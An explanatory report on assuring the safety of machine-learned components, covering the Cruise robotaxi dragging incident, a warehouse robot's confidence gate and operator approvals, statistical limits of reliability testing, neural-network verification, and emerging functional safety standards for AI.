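On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then drove on for about 20 feet, dragging her underneath at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024) includes a partly redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired.

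According to Exponent's analysis, the taxi's response depended partly on where the software located the impact. The impact was frontal and should have triggered an emergency stop. But the pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car. It was designed to respond to a side impact by moving the car into the outermost lane and stopping there. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map misplaced the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the position as a stopping place.

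Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software's trouble classifying the pedestrian made no difference, because after a collision it treated everything other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. The taxi would presumably have passed a test that fed in "side impact" and checked that it pulled over. Better information was available on board, since a side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not track them.

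Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the timelines in the published reports:

| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to its video and sound |
| 5.8 s | The software detects abnormal wheel movement and orders a stop |
| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to rest |

The remote staff connected while the taxi was moving. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici note in *CEDAR-42001* (2026) that the staff could not intervene before the manoeuvre ended. The taxi had stood still for a twentieth of a second, far too short for anyone to respond. Without the abnormal wheel movement, it might have travelled up to 100 feet further.

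Koopman argues that the software should at least have needed permission from the remote staff before moving again, because its recent data indicated that the car had probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her. Staying put unnecessarily blocks a lane and can cause another crash, but pulling over by mistake can drag someone along the road, which is worse. A better rule would let the car move only if it had good evidence that nobody was underneath, and would treat an uncertain impact location as a reason to wait.

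Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA's *Investigation* (2025) quotes the company's statement that with the update, the taxi "would have remained stationary". Cruise had stopped operating by the time the agency closed the case in January 2025.

### Ten seconds to answer

The warehouse robot waits for its operator, but waiting helps only if she has time to make a good decision. Exponent's analysis cites research on how long drivers take to notice and identify a hazard, decide what to do and start doing it. Attentive drivers need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average for a hazard they expect, and about 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night. Drivers may also miss an unexpected hazard altogether. The warehouse operator's task is harder than braking, because she has to read the request, look at the camera image and judge whether the movement is safe.

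Under the fifth rule, she receives 470 requests in a shift, about one a minute, and 85% of them are harmless. People tend to pay less attention to alarms that are usually false, an effect human-factors researchers call alarm fatigue. If she wrongly approves one in ten of the 70 hazardous requests, seven more hazardous commands go ahead, making 37 in all.

Raising the minimum confidence would catch more hazardous commands but also produce more requests. Suppose it halved the gate's misses to 15 and added 2,000 harmless requests. The operator would get a request every 12 seconds on average. If they arrived at random, more than half would be followed by another within the ten seconds she has to answer. She would have to rush or let requests expire, and her mistakes could easily outweigh the benefit of catching 15 more hazardous commands. The makers therefore can't choose the minimum confidence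 from the model's scores alone.

A timeout needs to do more than end the wait:

- Silence must count as a refusal, as it does in rule 3. If silence counted as consent, the busiest shifts would have the least supervision.
- A late approval must have no effect. Otherwise an operator working through a backlog could send the arm into a bay that has since filled with people.
- An approval must cover only the command she was shown, and the gate must check the robot's surroundings again just before it executes the command.
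- The model must not be able to resend an expired request immediately, because that would add to the backlog.

The robot also has to be safe while it waits for an answer. It should ask before the arm enters the bay, when standing still is harmless. If somebody could be hurt before a person can answer, the gate should brake the robot before asking. The software should log expired requests separately from refusals, since a rise in expired requests suggests the operator has too much to do.

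### What it takes to measure the miss rate

An imperfect confidence gate can be better than none. In the example, the gate and the operator together stop 63 of the 100 hazardous commands. A maker who has measured this benefit can reasonably count it as an extra layer of protection, but it is too small for the main layer. Even SIL 1 requires a rarely used safety function to work at least 90% of the time when needed.

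The maker first needs a definition of "hazardous" that does not depend on the model's own score. For rule 3, a hazardous movement could be any that brings the arm within a set distance of a person, as measured by a separate tracking system.

Someone then has to examine the commands the gate let through. If the maker reviews only the 470 escalated commands, it finds 70 hazardous ones and no misses. The 30 misses are among the 9,530 others, so a random sample of 1,000 of those would contain only about three.

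Staging hazards is quicker. If the gate missed 30 of 100 staged hazards, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would be roughly 22% to 40%. But testers can stage only hazards they think of, and a mannequin standing in a bright vest may be easier for the model to recognise than a worker crouching in the dark. The random sample is still worth the effort because it can reveal kinds of hazard the testers left out.

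Misses can also be concentrated in one place, which an overall miss rate doesn't show. If all 30 misses happened in one bay where sunlight dazzles the camera, the people who work there get far less protection than average. The maker should therefore report misses by place, task and lighting, and check whether other protections fail in the same situations. For example, a worker on a ladder might be out of view of the camera and above the beam of the floor-level scanner.

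The operator's error rate needs its own test. The maker can slip staged hazardous requests into her normal queue, make sure the robot cannot carry them out, and count how many she approves. The test has to run at normal volume, because someone who gets five requests in a quiet room will probably do better than someone who gets 470 in a shift.

These figures apply only to one version of the model, one threshold and one warehouse. If the owner retrains the model, its scores can change while the gate's code stays the same. The gate will still pass its conformance tests, but the maker will have to measure the miss rate again.

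## How much can testing establish about the learned component itself?

Testers have to decide what counts as a person and what counts as a miss before they can measure how often a model misses people. Unlike the gate, the model has no table of correct replies to settle this. Defining a person as "an upright shape between 1.4 and 2 m tall", for example, would leave out a worker who is kneeling, sitting in a wheelchair or showing only an arm from behind a stack of totes.

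*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines a model as a function *f* from inputs to outputs, which is correct if *f*(*x*) equals the true output *g*(*x*) for every input *x*. But *g* is usually unknown. A test set gives the value of *g* for a few thousand inputs, typically photographs that people have labelled "person" or "no person", and the tester counts how often the model's output differs from the label.

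This substitution causes several problems. If no photograph shows a worker on a ladder, the test doesn't check whether the model detects workers on ladders, although any reader would take "detect people" to include them. The people who label the photographs also make mistakes. If they get 1% of the labels wrong, a perfect model would score only 99%. Because no real model gets everything right, the maker also has to set a pass mark. With a pass mark of 99%, a model can miss ten people in a thousand and pass, even if all ten were in wheelchairs.

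Labels are even harder to obtain once a robot is in operation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can stop a vehicle's planned movement. If the vehicle brakes and nobody gets hurt, the braking may have prevented a collision or may have been unnecessary. To label the event, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, including how other people would have reacted, so the label depends on the quality of that reconstruction.

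### The 3/*T* bound

If dangerous failures, as defined by the maker, occur independently at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). That chance is about 5% when *λT* = 3, so a tester who has seen no failures in *T* hours can state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/*T*.

To show a failure rate below one per million hours, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, the tester needs about 3 million hours without a failure. That is 342 years for one robot running day and night, or 3.4 years for a hundred. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours, or 5.4 years for the hundred robots.

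*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a robot with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this robot's failure rate is below the limit.

The same reasoning works for separate encounters instead of hours. If a model misses a fraction *p* of the people it encounters, its chance of detecting all *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows how many staged encounters the model must complete without a miss to establish, with 95% confidence, that its miss rate is below a given *p*.

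| Claimed detection rate | Encounters without a miss | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 5 hours |
| At least 99% | 299 | 50 hours |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 | 500 hours |
| At least 99.99% | 29,956 | 5,000 hours |

A small team could do the first two in a fortnight. Each further nine multiplies the work by ten.

### How the assumptions fail

The bound assumes that the tests are independent, the software stays the same, and the test conditions match those of later use. All three assumptions are harder to defend for a learned component than for a relay.

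**Independence.** If a worker kneels in shadow for ten seconds, a camera taking 30 images a second records her 300 times. A model that misses her in one image will probably miss her in most of the others, so the 300 images provide little more evidence than one test. Salako and Muhammad call the assumption of independent decisions "only approximate, at best". Operating hours from a fleet have a similar weakness. A hundred robots can accumulate 342 years of operation in 3.4 calendar years, but they operate through only three or four winters. If low winter sun causes the model to miss people, it may do so in every robot in the building on the same morning. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) replaces the assumption of independence with a statistical model in which one failure can make the next more or less likely. An assessor then has to state how confident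 they are in either kind of dependence.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that test results support a reliability claim only if the tests used the same version of the software that the claim covers. If the owner retrains the model every three months, a hundred robots gather only about 219,000 hours with each version. The best bound they can reach is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1. A programmer can sometimes argue that a small change to ordinary software affects only one function, but that argument is hard to make after retraining, which can alter weights throughout a neural network.

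A steel beam that can hold two tonnes can also hold one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that software has no comparable continuity, because it fails under particular combinations of events rather than under too much of some measurable stress. A model that finds workers in a dark, crowded aisle may miss one in a bright, empty aisle if her jacket matches the wall. Test conditions therefore have to be a representative sample of later use, and making them harder than later use is not enough.

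The tester must also notice every failure. Simulation makes millions of hours of testing feasible, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the main doubt then concerns the test harness and the oracle, which decides whether a result is correct. For example, simulated warehouse workers behave only in ways that somebody programmed.

### The two papers of 1993

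Two papers published in 1993 made this limit well known. Butler and Finelli of NASA wrote one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, with aircraft computers in mind. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. A tester with one copy would wait an expected 1.14 million years for the first failure, and a tester with 10,000 copies would still wait 114 years.

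They also examined two possible ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. For an experimental program, the trend suggested that 23 bugs would have to be fixed before the program was good enough. Finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years if the program ran ten times a second.

The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let them vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two of them will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. When Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence predicted.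 One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everybody. Two learned detectors could both miss a worker whom a tote almost hides for the same reason, even if different companies trained them.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by asking how much confidence a failure-free test justifies. If an observer has no prior opinion about a program and it runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance of another million. A good development record helps less than one might expect. If a team's method has succeeded in all ten earlier projects, the corresponding formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that it will succeed in the next.

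Neither paper shows that every useful target is out of reach. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliable" for rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour and call 10⁻⁶ moderate. A thousand warehouse robots could gather the 3 million hours needed for the moderate rate in about four months, provided the assumptions held. Littlewood and Strigini complain in their 2011 article that readers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit, when they had meant that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

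According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, while another recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

### Using evidence from before the test

The 3/*T* bound does not use what the maker knew before the test. Bayesian methods include that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate that the test results then update. Zhao and colleagues warn that few people can justify a complete distribution. Choosing a convenient curve adds unintended assumptions, which can largely determine the answer when the test produces few or no failures.

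Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks for less. The assessor states a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal *ε*. The method then considers every distribution that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. Zhao and colleagues apply it to miles driven by autonomous vehicles, but it works for hours too. If a test of *T* hours produces no failures, the confidence that the rate is below a required limit *p* is at least

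*θ*e^(−*εT*) / (*θ*e^(−*εT*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pT*))

Suppose the warehouse robot's limit is one failure in a million hours and the designers aimed for one in 10 million. The table shows how much failure-free testing would then give 95% confidence that the robot meets the limit.

| Confidence before the test that the robot meets the goal | Hours needed | Time for 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million | 6.5 years |
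| 50% | 3.3 million | 3.7 years |
| 80% | 1.7 million | 2 years |
| 90% | 0.8 million | 11 months |
| 95% | None | None |

In the last row, the assessor was convinced before the robot moved, so the claim depends entirely on how well the assessor can justify the 95%. There is good reason to be suspicious of such a justification, since Strigini (2025) remarks in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses claiming that accidents are sufficiently improbable "are so often wrong".

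A single failure can greatly reduce confidence. With 90% prior confidence, a million hours without a failure gives at least 96% confidence in the limit. If one failure occurs in those hours, and the assessor had assumed only that no robot could do better than one failure in a billion hours, the guaranteed confidence drops to about 2%. In the least favourable case, a robot that met its goal would almost never fail in a test of this length, so the failure is strong evidence that the robot did not meet its goal. Confidence would fall less if the assessor could justify a narrower range of failure rates.

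The prior confidence also needs supporting evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, the record of similar systems, and verification of simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning. They note that nobody can yet prove the design of the learned parts correct. On the warehouse robot, the best prior evidence would thus concern the gate and the brakes. It could justify high confidence that the robot as a whole rarely hits anyone, but it would be weak evidence of how often the model misses a person.

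The same research group later refined the method. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future, which may be closer to what an owner wants to know. Salako and Muhammad find that when records are incomplete, even cautious use of the data can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. In their illustration, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions in one narrow set of conditions, with two false alarms and two missed hazards. If the log records only "four failures", an assessor cannot tell how many were dangerous. The warehouse robot's log should therefore distinguish a needless stop from a missed worker.

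### What a proof about a neural network covers

Testing tries individual inputs, while formal verification of a neural network covers every input in a defined set. A common property is local robustness. The verifier takes one photograph *x* and proves that the network gives the same answer for every image *x*′ in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount *δ*:

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) whenever |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *δ* for every pixel *i*

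Many verifiers pass ranges of values through the network. Suppose a neuron calculates 2*a* − *b* and replaces negative results with zero. If *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, the output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier passes this range to the next layer and repeats the process through the final layer. If the lowest possible score for "person" is still above the highest possible score for "no person", the verifier has proved the property for every image in the set, which is far too large to test image by image.

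The ranges widen as they pass through the layers because this simple method ignores how neurons that respond to the same pixels vary together. When the final ranges overlap, the verifier has to split the problem into cases, typically one where a neuron's output is zero and one where it is positive. Each neuron that could be in either state can double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons there could be about 10⁹⁰ cases, although good tools rule out most of them without checking each one.

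A standard example in this field is ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of its networks has 300 neurons, about 13,000 adjustable numbers (parameters) and only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Because there are so few inputs, researchers have been able to prove properties over whole ranges of flight situations. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model released in 2024, has about 7 billion parameters, roughly half a million times as many. Verification tools can now handle much larger networks than those of ACAS Xu, especially when the inputs are limited to small changes to one image. But the difficulties of scale and specification that Zheng and colleagues describe for large models were still unsolved in 2026.

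Faster tools would not solve the specification problem. Local robustness means the answer stays the same, not that it is right. If the network misses the worker in the original photograph, a successful proof guarantees it misses her in all the neighbouring images too. The proof also doesn't cover what happens when she kneels down, because that changes far more pixels, by far larger amounts, than *δ* allows. Zheng and colleagues add that a proven property of a model gives practical assurance only if somebody connects it to the surrounding system's requirements.

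### From a safety target to a miss rate per image

Pai works out such a connection for a property that is measured instead of proven. His example is an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A neural network checks camera images for the sign. The safety analysis allows the network and its supporting software to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

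The system examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability *m*, and the images are independent, the chance of failure is

Σ C(12, *i*) *m*ⁱ (1 − *m*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. With *m* = 0.124, the result is almost exactly 2 in 10,000. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, which gives about 0.5 in 10,000. A network that is wrong in one image out of ten can therefore be good enough for the system. He also calculates that a test with at least 26,393 independent images would keep the measured error rate within 0.012 of the true one, with a probability of at least 99.9%.

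The low system failure rate depends on the 12 images being independent, and they are not. Suppose glare hides one sign in ten throughout the approach, and the network finds all the others in every image. The network misses the sign in 10% of images, as the requirement allows, but the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated. He argues that the calculation is still valid for setting requirements, but that testers can't use it to show that the system meets them. For that, they must use realistic, correlated sequences. The glare example shows why the requirement for single images is not enough and why the requirement for complete approaches is also needed. By the same rule as before, a tester would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign to show directly that the system meets the target.

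People applying the method must use judgement to decide how serious a missed warning is, describe the airports and weather in which the system will work, and collect images that represent them. Pai also leaves out false alarms and assumes that nothing in view resembles a "No Entry" sign. The target is fairly lenient because the pilot is still the main protection and the system only adds to it.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) raises a more basic objection to giving a model a failure probability at all. It argues that methods designed for random hardware failures do not suit machine learning, because a model's failures are systematic and failure statistics do not reveal their causes. Pai agrees that his network always gives the same answer to the same image, but he finds the randomness in the inputs. If Pr(*x*) is the probability that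 the network encounters image *x*, its failure probability is the sum of Pr(*x*) over all the images it gets wrong.

This answers the mathematical part of the objection, but the probability then depends on the model's surroundings as well as the model. If the owner moves the warehouse robot to a building with different lighting, the failure probability can change even if the model stays the same. Khlaaf's practical point also still holds, because a tester who knows that the model misses 1% of workers still has to find out which ones.

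### AMLAS-RL and the delivery vehicle

An assurance case can combine performance figures with evidence about how engineers trained the model and chose the tests. AMLAS is a method for building such cases for machine learning. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt it to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from rewards. AMLAS-RL has six stages:

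1. Define the component's role and the safety requirements it must meet.
2. Translate those into requirements that the engineers can use.
3. Plan the training, the developers' own tests and the final verification.
4. Train the model and test it.
5. Have a separate team verify it.
6. Integrate it into the complete system and test that.

The developers do not see the verification plan while building the model, so they cannot tune it to pass those particular tests.

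The example is a simulated delivery vehicle with three requirements. It must reach its destination before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. The verification team ran 500 missions with random starting positions and 250 that started close to the obstacle. They also used data from 5,000 runs to build a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour for the PRISM model checker.

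| | Requirement | Developers' tests | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle met all three requirements with random starts but failed two of them when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should go back to the planning stage. The model was the same in both sets of tests, so the results depended on which starting positions the testers chose. If starts near the obstacle are rare in use, the overall averages may still be acceptable, but a vehicle that always loads beside the obstacle would start there every time.

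Even the favourable results don't establish that the component meets its requirements. The developers' 60.2% success rate came from 1,000 missions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 63%. Because that rate is so close to the required 60%, they would need roughly 160,000 missions to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 60%. The requirement for unsafe zones is worded as a limit, but the reported figures are averages, and an average of 15.5 is compatible with many missions that exceed 20.

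The printed PRISM formulas also seem to contain a mistake. The paper defines code 2 as a collision and code 3 as arrival, but the formulas require code 2 in at least 60% of missions and code 3 in at most 10%, which would mean the vehicle must crash in most missions. The reported results make sense only if the codes are swapped, so this is probably a printing error, but a reviewer of the assurance case would have to notice it.

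AMLAS-RL assumes that the original safety requirements are right. The engineers must judge whether a 10% collision rate is acceptable, whether the simulator resembles the real vehicle, and whether the verification team has thought of the dangerous starting positions. Imrie and colleagues have not yet applied the method to a physical robot, though they plan to.

### Should a learned component carry a safety claim?

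Zheng and colleagues want the architecture to put explicit boundaries around learned models instead of making a large model the trusted core of the machine. Khlaaf's objection to failure rates supports a similar view, although she recommends better risk assessment of the whole system and does not propose a ban on claims about models. Bounding the model this way works well for the warehouse robot's 0.5 m stop because the laser scanner, gate and brakes provide the protection, and their PFH calculation can be done without a figure for how often the model drives towards a rack.

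The position is harder to maintain where no simple sensor can detect a person. Suppose a worker forgets to log into a bay and kneels behind the totes. The floor-level scanner cannot see into the bay, so only the camera and the model could detect her before the arm moves in. The designers could fit a light curtain across every bay, which would restore a simple protection at some cost. If they decide against it, her safety depends partly on the model whether or not anyone makes a claim about it, and without a claim that dependence would go unmeasured.

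The alternative is a bounded statistical claim, the kind that Pai's method leads to. For the warehouse robot, it might read: "Version 12 of the model detects a person in a shelf bay in at least 99% of encounters, at 95% confidence, in the lighting, clothing and postures listed." A test with 299 independent encounters and no misses could support it, and a reader can see what the claim leaves out. If the designers need more than testing can show, they can relax the requirements. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this for some systems, at least early in their working life, so that the decision is openly about acceptable risk and does not stretch the evidence.

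For this robot, the bounded claim seems reasonable up to about 99% or 99.9%, where the tests take weeks or months. Stronger protection should come from parts whose correct behaviour somebody can write down. If workers forget to log in on 1% of visits and the model misses 1% of people, both protections fail on one visit in 10,000 only if the two failures are independent. They may not be, because a worker in a hurry may be more likely to forget to log in and also to reach in quickly from the side, so that the camera sees only her arm. If the model misses 20% of the workers who forget to log in, both protections fail on one visit in 500. The staged encounters therefore have to include people who behave like those workers.

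## How do the functional safety standards treat learned components?

A test with 299 encounters can support the claim that the warehouse robot's model detects 99% of the people in a shelf bay, but an assessor also needs a standard to judge the claim against, and the current ones offer little help. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence as a software technique for correcting faults and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 has no requirements specific to machine learning. Several newer documents are meant to fill this gap, most by classifying learned components or the hazards they cause.

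### Sorting AI by its role

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as TR 5469, is a technical report. It contains guidance but no requirements, so nobody can certify a robot against it, but later documents build on its terms. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that supervise AI-controlled equipment, and AI that engineers use to develop a safety function.

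TR 5469 also grades how closely the AI is tied to the safety function. The last column gives examples of how the levels might apply to the warehouse robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make decisions automatically | A camera model stops the arm when it detects a person |
| A2 | Works inside the system but cannot make decisions automatically | A model warns that the scanner's window is getting dirty |
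| B1 | Helps only in development, but the resulting function can decide automatically | A language model writes the gate's code |
| B2 | Helps only in development, with no automatic decisions | A language model suggests tests for the gate |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A model changes how often the gate has to brake |
| D | Is outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it | A model on another computer reads delivery notes |

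One ISO/IEC example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The model that drives the warehouse robot does this, although it seems to belong at level D because it runs on its own computer and can reach the motors only through the gate.

If a fault disables the gate's braking routine and goes unnoticed until a test at the start of the next eight-hour shift, it lasts four hours on average. If the model drives too close to something once in 100 hours, there is about a 4% chance that the robot will need the gate during those four hours. If a retrained model drives too close every few minutes, the robot will almost certainly need the gate in that time. The gate fails no more often than before, but each failure is about 25 times as likely to end in a collision. The SIL calculation for this robot still holds because it assumed that the gate would be needed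 during every failure. A maker who had claimed a lower SIL because the model drives cautiously would have to check that claim again after every retraining.

TR 5469 covers only protective functions. IEC 61508 puts safe design first in reducing risk, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. TR 5469 offers no method for AI in safe design or in information for users. If a planning model laid out the warehouse so that robots and people never met, TR 5469 would not cover the model's work.

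### Three technology classes

The other half of the scheme sorts AI by how far existing methods apply to it:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the AI with existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that give the AI the properties it needs.
- **Class III:** nobody can yet identify a sufficient set of methods.

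How the standards treat a learned component depends largely on whether anyone understands the relationship it has learned. A formula fitted to measurements of speed, load and stopping distance can be compared with the physics of braking, but no comparable theory relates the pixels of an image to the presence of a person. ISO/IEC accepts that it is hard to demonstrate compatibility with functional safety requirements in such cases. It also warns that if a model keeps learning in use, its behaviour moves away from what testers examined, and it may come to give too little weight to rare but dangerous situations.

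Components built with the same technique can fall into different classes. Engineers have proved properties of the small ACAS Xu neural networks over whole ranges of inputs, so one could argue that those networks belong in class II. A vision-language-action model with billions of parameters, used to recognise any person in any posture, looks more like class III. The assessor and the maker may well disagree about the boundary, because it depends on which additional methods each considers sufficient.

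### The third edition of IEC 61508

The 2025 drafts of the third edition adopt these categories as "software technology classes". Under the draft of Part 1, the standard applies to class I, and to class II in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification still in preparation. The draft does not list class III as covered.

A note in the same draft allows SILs to apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. A supplier could therefore describe a processor for neural networks as suitable for SIL 2. Such a rating would cover how often the processor fails and how its maker developed it, but not whether the network running on it can detect, for example, a kneeling worker.

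The draft of Part 3, on software, is harder to interpret. IEC writes that this part "does apply" to class I, then names classes II and III after a semicolon with no verb. The part may apply to all three classes, or the drafters may have lost words that limited or excluded the other two. The cross-references to the class definitions in Part 4 are also inconsistent. Part 1 gives 3.2.15 to 3.2.17, while Part 3 gives 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. The numbers in Part 1 were probably one too high, because 3.2.17 in the table of contents of IEC's draft of Part 4 is "direct verification", a term about software tools.

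Even on the reading that puts class III in scope, the draft software part gives engineers no method for training a network, choosing its data or deciding when it is good enough. According to its foreword, its only material on AI is a set of references, in the scope, to external guidance (IEC, 2025).

The summaries of the final drafts do not resolve the ambiguity. For Part 1, IEC still describes AI as a clarification of the scope and places related requirements only in the hazard and risk analysis and in references to external guidance. The two clauses it names there concern human factors and security, not AI. IEC's list of changes to Part 3 does not mention AI. It mentions "data driven systems", but in IEC 61508 this older term means software that engineers adapt through configuration data, such as the track layout in a signalling system.

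IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 on 1 June 2026 and has scheduled voting on both parts to close on 13 November 2026. That fits the expected publication in early 2027.

### TS 22440

Class II depends on TS 22440. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2 describes a joint working group that combines AI specialists with functional safety specialists from the committee responsible for IEC 61508. Part 1 is to contain the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. The series covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469, with specific details on machine learning.

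Part 3 of TS 22440 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project entry, *Artificial intelligence*. If the third edition of IEC 61508 appears before the requirements in TS 22440 are ready, it will cover a maker's class II component only in combination with an unfinished document. TS 22440 will not replace the existing functional safety standards. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, describes Part 3 as a companion to whichever of them apply.

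### Hazards without a fault

A robot that uses a learned model can injure someone even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such cases in road vehicles. It defines the safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by an inadequate specification or inadequate performance. The 0.5 m in the warehouse robot's rule 2 would be an inadequate specification, and a model that misses a kneeling worker would have inadequate performance. The worker's posture is the "triggering condition", the circumstance that turns the weakness into a hazard.

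ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. If the maker knows of a hazardous scenario, it can improve the design or restrict where the vehicle operates, then test the result against a criterion set in advance. The maker has to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example by sampling real traffic or running the vehicle for a long time, and keep watching for them after release. An argument based on hours without an incident is subject to the 3/*T* bound, so it can support only modest claims about rare events.

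The general risk assessment for machinery under ISO 12100 covers hazards that arise with or without a failure, but it has no detailed procedure for analysing the weaknesses of learned perception. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), by the head of safety at Amazon Robotics, illustrates what such an analysis might find by applying system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to a warehouse robot with learned perception. An analyst using STPA looks for control actions that would be unsafe in a particular context, such as a stop command that comes too late, and then for their possible causes.

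Several of his hypothetical scenarios involve no broken component. In one, staff wear yellow vests that do not match the training data. In another, new lighting reduces the perception system's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without triggering an alarm. In a third, the owner runs 50 robots in a system designed for 20, and the delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At its top speed of 2 m/s, a robot then travels 0.36 m before reacting, up from about 0.04 m.

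Negri proposes a supervisor that detects unfamiliar inputs and degraded sensors and slows the robot in stages. He also requires the perception system to detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 scenarios. That many scenarios would measure the detection rate well, but a system that met the requirement could still miss one hazard in 50. If a robot with that miss rate met a person within its braking distance once an hour and had no other protection, it would fail dangerously about every 50 hours, whereas SIL 1 requires an average of at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. Much of the design's safety would therefore have to come from its separate proximity check. The slides list all eight safety requirements as satisfied by the new architecture, although the field trials had not yet been scheduled as of March 2026.

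### ISO/PAS 8800 and the next ISO 26262

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) directly addresses AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement among countries than a full standard, so a committee can publish it sooner. ISO/PAS 8800 covers errors in an AI component that could make the vehicle behave dangerously, whether they come from a fault or from inadequate performance, so it draws on both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

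| Document | Source of the hazard | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in electronics and software | Safety goals with ASILs, development records, hardware failure rates, independent reviews |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | A working system with an inadequate specification or performance | Triggering conditions, tests of known scenarios, a search for unknown ones, monitoring after release |
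| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors in an AI component from either cause | An assurance case covering the component's requirements, data, tests, possible errors and operation |

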